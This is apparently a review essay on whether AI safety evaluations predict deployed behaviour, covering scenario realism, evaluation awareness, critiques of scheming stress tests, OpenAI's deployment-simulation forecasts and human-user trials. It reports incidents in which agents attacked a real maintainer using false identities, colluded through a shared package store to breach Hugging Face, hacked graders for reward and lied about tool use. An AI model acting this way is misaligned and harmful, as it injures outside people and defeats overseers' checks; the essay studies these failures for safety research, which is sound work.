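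So the revision changed what happened in the scenarios as well as how real they looked, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of awareness. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite an evaluation of Google's Gemini models in which measured sabotage fell almost to zero after researchers made the environments more realistic. But the researchers also removed nudges towards misconduct at the same time, so the drop can't be attributed to realism alone.

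Running the models inside real programming software instead of an imitation raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate in programming scenarios from 9 to 21 per cent, but Opus 4.8's only from 2 to 3 per cent. Even with opening requests copied from real sessions, neither this method nor the revision method alone brought either model's win rate to 20 per cent.

More realism is not always the best use of a budget. When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar amount on longer tests with many attempts, the worst attempt showed more concerning behaviour than the tests revised for realism did, though it looked less realistic. Longer tests with many attempts therefore suit a search for faults, but a developer who wants to rely on a test that finds no faults has more reason to spend the budget on realism.

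### Realistic to whom?

Some researchers ask people whether their scenarios seem realistic. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts models in charge of business decisions. In one example, a model managing a farm must choose between a plan that meets its target for crop yields but causes small injuries to some workers and a safer plan that misses the target. In a comparison set, the harmful option damages only cheap, replaceable objects. Twenty-five people rated the realism of the scenarios, which averaged 4.0 out of 5 when people were at risk and 3.4 when only objects were.

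In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had five people rate each of 100 scenarios from their set of 904. They report an overall realism score of 4.10 out of 5, but this average includes ratings for how clear the user's intention was, how important the situation was and how well the scenario tested the intended behaviour. The two ratings closest to realism were lower, at 3.86 for how likely the situation was in real use and 3.91 for how natural the exchange felt.

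These ratings can filter out absurd plots, but they are weak evidence that a scenario will seem real to a model, because people and models detect different things. In the supply-chain test, GPT-6 Astra found a programming error in a simulated CAPTCHA. A person reading a summary of the scenario would not have seen it. Models are also trained on a great deal of text about AI tests, and may recognise a plot that seems new to a rater.

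The raters may also have judged something other than what the model saw. Simhi and colleagues asked how realistic the situation seemed, but the model receives that situation with exactly two options and instructions to reply with a letter. Conflicts between profit and safety are realistic, but few managers resolve them by choosing between two lettered options. Even a situation that everyone finds realistic may be rare.

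### The argument over stress tests

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took it as a new phrase. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this episode with research on whether AI models scheme, meaning secretly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. They work at the UK AI Security Institute and don't dismiss the danger, but they argue that many of the studies rely on anecdotes, lack proper comparisons, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe the results in language that assumes human-like intentions.

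The blackmail scenario is one of Summerfield and colleagues' main examples. Its designers acknowledged that they had ruled out other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the result shows models can produce harmful behaviour, but say it reveals little about whether they tend to do so in less contrived situations. They compare the model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show how the actor treats people offstage.

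They also suspect that some findings sound alarming only because of the story around them. If a model is told to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and wavers between the two, nobody would worry. If the conflicting instructions are to finish a task and to shut down, the same wavering looks like resistance to human control. An experiment with both stories could show how much of the behaviour comes from conflicting instructions in general.

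Supporters of stress tests can reply that a contrived case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, as Mook argued about laboratory experiments, and that it can warn developers before anyone is harmed. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can usefully point out worst cases, but they want to know whether the behaviour is repeatable. A tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may have made a mistake, but a player who does it systematically is probably cheating.

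Anthropic's researchers also argued that similar behaviour in models from different companies indicates a fundamental risk rather than one company's quirk. This would be more persuasive if the models had behaved alike across many unrelated scenarios. When they all face the same heavily constrained choice, the constraints may produce the agreement.

Another reply is that a model capable of scheming is dangerous even if it has no inclination to scheme. Summerfield and colleagues answer that this is a lesser danger, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. But a compliant model can still do harm when its user is malicious or its instructions leave a gap.

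Some later tests include the comparisons that the critics asked for. On *ManagerBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harm to people in 96 per cent of scenarios, but much of its caution was apparently a reluctance to choose any option described as harmful. When only cheap objects would be damaged, it chose the option that met its goal just 13 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was less safe but distinguished more sharply between people and objects. It avoided harm to people in only 44 per cent of scenarios, and accepted damage in 97 per cent of those where only objects were at risk.

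Souly, Fronsdal and their co-workers also checked whether unclear instructions were to blame in the supply-chain test. They took the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to break the rules and added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The most severe attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Most of the original attacks had depended on a gap in the instructions, as the critics would expect, but in four runs the model still attacked despite an explicit rule against it.

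## Test results compared with deployed behaviour

A developer can check whether a safety test predicts real behaviour by forecasting a model's behaviour before release and measuring it afterwards. Outsiders can rarely do this because developers keep the records of real conversations private. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's records in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had new models continue old ChatGPT conversations, forecast how often each model would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

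### Replaying old conversations

The method, deployment simulation, starts with a random sample of conversations between users and the current model. Williams and colleagues cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. They searched these replies for new kinds of misconduct, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each reply for known kinds. For example, if 20 of 10,000 replies misreported what a software tool had done, the forecast for that fault would be 200 per 100,000. They then froze the forecasts and grading instructions, and graded real replies the same way after the release.

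r(X → Y) is the rate at which model X misbehaves when it continues conversations collected from model Y. It estimates r(X), the rate at which X misbehaves after release. Unlike invented scenarios, a random sample of these conversations reflects how often each situation arises, as long as people use X for the same things as Y.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out conversations with attached files and those from business customers, OpenAI staff and outside software that calls the models, so the results apply mainly to ordinary chats. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of delusions, and most of the others concerned misleading conduct, such as claiming to have finished a task.

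The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so it couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to the results. For the earlier models, the team made the comparisons in retrospect.

### Forecasts and outcomes

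OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, made up of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. It covered nine of the harmful-content categories. Across three releases, the real rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54 per cent). Across all 20 categories, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of changes this large.

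Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts involved extremist content. The models gave no unsafe answers to those prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without these three cases, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7, a much smaller difference.

The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, with the real rates for the previous model.

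| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

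The forecast correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It wrongly predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for information. The rate instead more than tripled, to 21 times the predicted value.

Across 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes from three releases, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less informative than it looks, because some kinds of misconduct are a hundred times as common as others and usually stay that way. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecasts and outcomes, and using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecasts gives 0.87. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor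 of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change would also have given a median error of about 1.5.

Williams and colleagues had registered a formal comparison with this assumption of no change. If K of N real replies show a fault and the forecast rate was p, the forecast's loss is

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

which is lower when the forecast made the outcome less surprising. Deployment simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The test gave p = 0.66, so it provided no evidence that the simulation was better.

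A few common behaviours largely determine this result. Compared with the no-change assumption, the simulation did worst on fabricated facts, and its advantage on lying about tools was almost as large as its deficit there. Without fabricated facts, its average loss would have been lower than that of the no-change assumption. A copying error in the fabricated-facts category put the registered rate for GPT-5.2 at 74 per 100,000 instead of the true 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. Williams and colleagues found and corrected the error after seeing the outcomes. Before the corrections, p was 0.20.

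They point out that the simulation did better where behaviour had changed. It came closer than the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and for three of the other nine. But dividing the results this way favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to do badly when the change is large. A developer also doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change.

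The simulation also estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### Errors from the simulated environment

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different requests to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until real GPT-5.4 conversations were available and had GPT-5.4 continue those too. They then made two comparisons:

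error from the environment: r(5.4 → 5.4) compared with r(5.4)

error from the conversations: r(5.4 → 5.2) compared with r(5.4 → 5.4)

The first comparison uses the same model and conversation openings on both sides, so any difference beyond chance must come from the environment. In the second, only the source of the conversations differs. The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with software different from what serves the public. They have since fixed this.

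This is encouraging, because developers can improve their software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But they can make the first comparison only after release, when the forecast has already served its purpose. The two errors can also partly cancel each other out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the environment was realistic.

Real-world rates also change while a model is in use. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. OpenAI updated the models' instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations for forecasts, although they used a longer period themselves.

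The environment is much harder to reproduce for agents, which may make hundreds of calls to software tools in one task. An unreleased model using the live tools could do the damage that the forecast is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with Codex, the company's programming agent. They gave this second model the original record, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

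A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same work and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator had none of this help and 49.5 per cent when it had all of it, almost the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable. However, GPT-5.4 was both imitator and judge, and another judge might notice differences that it misses. The sample also included only work for which the researchers had the complete code. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 repeat its own past work in the simulation, and it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the original work. This supports using the simulation for a model already in use, but it doesn't test whether the simulation can forecast how a new model will behave.

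### Fewer signs of a test

Real conversations contain few of the features that lead a model to classify a conversation as a test. Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 conversations, simulated ones and several traditional evaluations. They used a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify whether each record came from an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the records in every type of traditional evaluation as evaluations, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. It often relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations that it misclassified, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

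In two groups of alignment evaluations, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in such a test in 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of samples, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. It reasoned about how people or programs were overseeing it in 62 and 76 per cent of those evaluations, compared with 0.12 per cent of real conversations. The simulated rates for all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

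These averages mostly describe ordinary requests. A model may still suspect a test in the rare conversation that offers a chance to do serious harm, because an unusual task can look like a test. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own past conversations in this comparison. A new model would be continuing an older model's conversations, so it might notice more differences between the earlier replies and its own style.

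### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's private records, so Williams and colleagues tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each continued 100,000 of these conversations.

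The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. In 63.9 per cent of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. That is a weak basis for choosing between models, but it suggests that real requests remain useful even when they are two or three years old.

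An outside auditor would also usually lack the model's full reasoning, because developers don't tend to publish it. For the categories of misleading conduct, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error on WildChat from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. Some faults are defined partly by the model's reasoning. "Fabricated facts", for example, means presenting something as true after reasoning that it isn't.

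### Behaviour too rare to appear

If a fault occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible after a clean result is usually taken to be the one that would produce such a result 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a behaviour never appears in 100,000 test conversations, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is about 3 per 100,000. A service with ten million conversations a day could have 300 cases daily and still be consistent with that result. Lowering the bound to one in ten million would take about 30 million conversations without a case.

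The calculation assumes that the grader catches every case. If it catches half, the bound after 100,000 clean conversations doubles to about 6 per 100,000. In its announcement, OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at one case in 200,000 messages and recommends using deployment simulation to supplement adversarial testing, not replace it.

Finding a new kind of fault is harder than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would detect any new fault that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. A fault that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average in a sample of that size, with about a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The search found nothing new, which rules out unknown faults above that rate only if the search is as sensitive as they assumed. The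 evidence for that is limited. They found that the search would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that fault was fairly common.

Some researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 gives a model access to someone's passwords, and a test of 100,000 such conversations finds no theft. The upper bound on the theft rate in this group is 3 per 100,000, so these conversations add at most 3 thefts per 100 million conversations to the overall rate. An ordinary random sample would need to be 1,000 times as large to give the same bound. But testers have to know which situations are risky, and old conversations may not include anything like what a more capable model will be able to do.

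### A real attack and its reconstruction

Rare misconduct by an AI model may be discovered only when something goes wrong. An investigation of the incident provides evidence similar to a medical case report about a single patient with an unusual condition. It can show that something happened and suggest causes to test, but it can't show how often such misconduct occurs.

AISI built its supply-chain test after an incident in July 2026, when it was testing whether seven models could break into computers on practice networks. The models had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in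 a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Errors in the prompts also led some agents to believe they could not solve the task within its rules. These errors don't fully explain the misconduct, since agents in some runs misbehaved even though they had the information they needed.

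In the real runs, Mythos 5 acted without permission in 9 of 43 (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). The later simulated supply-chain test put the two models in the same order, with rates of 60 and 7 per cent. The real and simulated rates aren't comparable, because the real ones include any unsanctioned action, while the test counted only attempts to deliver malicious code and began after a long series of failures. The real runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

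Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the most serious case from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's record of its work with a summary that fits in the model's memory. The researchers made such a summary of the real run and corrected wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. In some runs, a model continued the task from there while another model imitated the internet. In others, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the rules of the exercise. They also varied the summary to include between 0 and 16 clarifications, such as a statement that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

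With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. Yet with 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparations for an attack as well as attempts. If the model's true rate with 16 clarifications were below 89 per cent, the chance of getting 25 out of 25 would be less than 5 per cent. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

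Mythos 5 frequently continued the attack while stating, when asked, that it would harm real people, so a safety test that only asked the model what would be harmful would have given a misleadingly good result. Five of the six other models in the main comparison did the same. The gap between answers and conduct depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

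Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers on this point, it cited a file of instructions for an AI programming assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12 per cent, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although it was 2026. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found, from any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks by acting on convenient false beliefs. They had too little information about the training to test this.

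The reconstruction matched the real case in its main conduct and in the false claim that a real person was simulated. But it began after Mythos 5 had already decided on the attack. The chance of such an attack in a new evaluation is

P(attack) = P(reaching this point) × P(continuing | reaching this point)

and the reconstruction estimates only the last term. The edited summary and imitated internet may also have affected the result. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it so often recognised the simulation. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but it also seemed more aware that the researchers might be testing its alignment.

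In this incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76 per cent for simulation awareness in the company's internal use of its models. They recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model says that nothing is real, because a model that believes this in a test may also believe it elsewhere.

Even when a model never misbehaves in a test, evaluators need to know why. In AISI's later test, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its reasoning for not doing so most often involved practical obstacles. Opus 5 tried to in 1 per cent of runs, but mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or against the rules. GPT-5.5 might therefore behave worse than Opus 5 in a setting where an attack is easier.

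### Agents that attacked Hugging Face

Another incident in July 2026 began when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a specified flaw to break into software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

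The agents were mainly trying to find out how ExploitGym would score them. They had already worked out how to generate the correct answers without breaking into anything, but they expected a grader to read their records and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers. Instead, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they gained access to Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

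Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, and agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined the discussions more often, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of impossibility alone.

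OpenAI's earlier checks had covered other situations. ExploitGym measures hacking ability, and the company's monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal programming work rather than research runs. The main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. A deployment simulation based on ChatGPT conversations would probably have missed the danger too, because it tests single replies to users, whereas these agents worked together for days. Some of the clearest warnings came from the research systems. Agents had used the package store to exchange messages since May, and in late June staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run but decided it could continue.

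After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions used in OpenAI's public products. These agents' behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do the same. Good behaviour in the public products would also have been weak evidence that the research runs were safe.

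The number of agents makes the evidence look stronger than it is. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board soon joined the attack, but they read the same messages and mostly ran on the same model, so they are closer to one observation than to 533 independent ones. Wijk and colleagues also selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so the 90 per cent figure doesn't apply to the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched.

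Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts to review, many millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

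In its own review, OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the main model, and that training sometimes rewarded them. In one case, an agent broke into the place where the reference solution was stored, copied the solution and received a reward. Training is therefore a plausible cause of this behaviour, but the review didn't include a comparison with a model trained without such rewards.

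The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a fuller investigation would need. Investigators should be able to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier examples. They could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

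## Trials that replace simulated users with people

Replaying old conversations can show how a new model would answer, but not what a person would do with the answer. Someone who asks about a headache may leave out an important symptom, misread the advice or ignore it. A test of the model alone doesn't include this behavior, and a simulated user only imitates it. Several research teams have therefore recruited people, randomly assigned some of them to use a language model, and compared them with people who worked without one.

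### Medical decisions by the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain and included some irrelevant details. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

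Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the models answered the questions themselves from the full scenarios, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using models named one, about 47 per cent of the control group would have done so.

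The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people in identifying relevant conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. The question about level of care had only one right answer, and the gap on it was much smaller.

### Where the conversations failed

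The table shows how often the models named a relevant condition when working alone, and how often one came up in their conversations with people.

| Model | Model alone | In conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of this drop occurred because people didn't tell the models enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person apparently withheld information on purpose to test the model's suggestions.

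The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

Users also failed to report a relevant condition in roughly half or more of the conversations that included one. Such a condition came up in about 69 per cent of conversations, but fewer than 34.5 per cent of answers contained one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Of the conditions that users named in their answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, so users did little better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

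*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) similarly criticizes medical benchmarks for starting from cases that are already well described. Patients often give vague accounts or play down their symptoms, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can work out what is wrong from a patient's own account.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests could have predicted their results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60 per cent pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on the exam questions for a condition while fewer than 20 per cent of its users answered correctly.

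In the other test, GPT-4o played the patient. It received a scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions, ten times for each combination of model and scenario. These simulated patients did better than people on both questions, naming a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases and choosing the right level of care in 57.3 per cent.

The researchers also fitted lines to predict the human score for each scenario from the simulated score. For the level of care, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means that when the simulated score was 10 points higher, the human score was 3.3 points higher on average. For conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. Each line was based on only ten scenarios, and the margins of error for the slopes ranged from 0.25 to 0.51.

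Bean and colleagues describe the simulated scores for the level of care as only weakly predictive, but a small slope doesn't necessarily mean a weak correlation. The two are related by

correlation = slope × (spread of simulated scores / spread of human scores)

where spread is the standard deviation. The simulated scores were extremely spread out, because in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patients were right either every time or never. If the simulated scores had a standard deviation of 45 points and the human scores one of 20, a slope of 0.33 would mean a correlation of about 0.74. The simulation may therefore have been a fair guide to which decisions people find hard, even though it was a poor guide to how many people get them right. For naming conditions, it showed no sign of being useful for either purpose.

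### Simulated customers

Developers also use simulated users to test agents that handle customer service requests, such as changing an order. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the 165 tasks of the τ-bench benchmark. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and seldom showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. This created an "easy mode" in which agents succeeded more often than with people.

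Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with a simulated customer, then chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0 to 100 per cent. They gave these 18 tasks to people. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60 per cent. These errors largely cancelled out across the six levels, and the agent averaged 45.2 per cent with people and 50 per cent in simulation.

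Some of the surprising success on the hardest tasks probably reflects how the researchers chose them. An agent that succeeds on a task 20 per cent of the time still has a 33 per cent chance of failing five times in a row, so a few tasks that looked impossible may have been just difficult. This doesn't explain the poor results at the 60 per cent level. The average retail task had a simulated success rate of about 68 per cent, so the same effect should have made those tasks look slightly harder than they were.

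The average also combined groups with different success rates. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results differed more from the human results for the second group.

Researchers can make a simulated user more realistic by training it on real conversations, much as image restoration researchers made artificial noise more realistic by measuring real cameras. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 exam questions with a model's help, and found that the model's accuracy when it worked alone didn't predict people's accuracy when they used it. Training a simulated user on some of these conversations raised the correlation between simulated and real users' results on new questions by more than 20 points.

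### Novices in a laboratory

Language models outperform experts on several tests of biological knowledge, which has raised concerns that they could help untrained people do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

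Only four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks. The model group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. With two more successes, the model group would have had the higher rate.

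Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without, a difference of 15 percentage points and a ratio of 2.25. The trial provided strong evidence against that difference, since a rough 95 per cent interval for the true difference runs from −9 to 6 points, but it didn't rule out the ratio. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes with some confidence that there was no large effect. That conclusion is reasonable for the difference in percentage points, but not for the ratio.

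The model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. Pooling all five, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is better treated as a reason to run another trial than as a finding.

Models helped novices much more when the work consisted of answering questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also outperformed experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had no more than 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

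Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks with expert-written questions leave out much of the difficulty of practical work, and that novices may not notice when a model is wrong. However, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the UK AI Security Institute's studies found substantial gains for non-experts.

### Good results that carried over

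Google's medical chatbot AMIE had matched or outperformed doctors in studies with actors playing patients, and it later did well with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients talked to AMIE before an urgent appointment at a clinic in Boston. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one for 90 per cent of the 98 patients who then saw a doctor. Other doctors, who weren't told which plans came from AMIE, rated its diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as those of the patients' own doctors, but rated its plans as less practical and less cost-effective.

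This is encouraging, but the patients were a selected group. The clinic had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints and anyone whose only available device was a phone. A doctor also watched every conversation. The 90 per cent may be somewhat too high, because the patients' doctors received AMIE's list before the appointment. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the list could have influenced the doctor's conclusion.

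A much larger trial in China tested a chatbot called PreA, which interviews patients and writes a report for a specialist. Its developers had refined it with patients, health workers and simulated patients. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 people at two hospitals to use PreA alone, use it with staff help or go straight to the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after patients used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes without it. Patients who used PreA also found it easier to communicate with the doctor, though they knew which group they were in. Staff help made no detectable difference.

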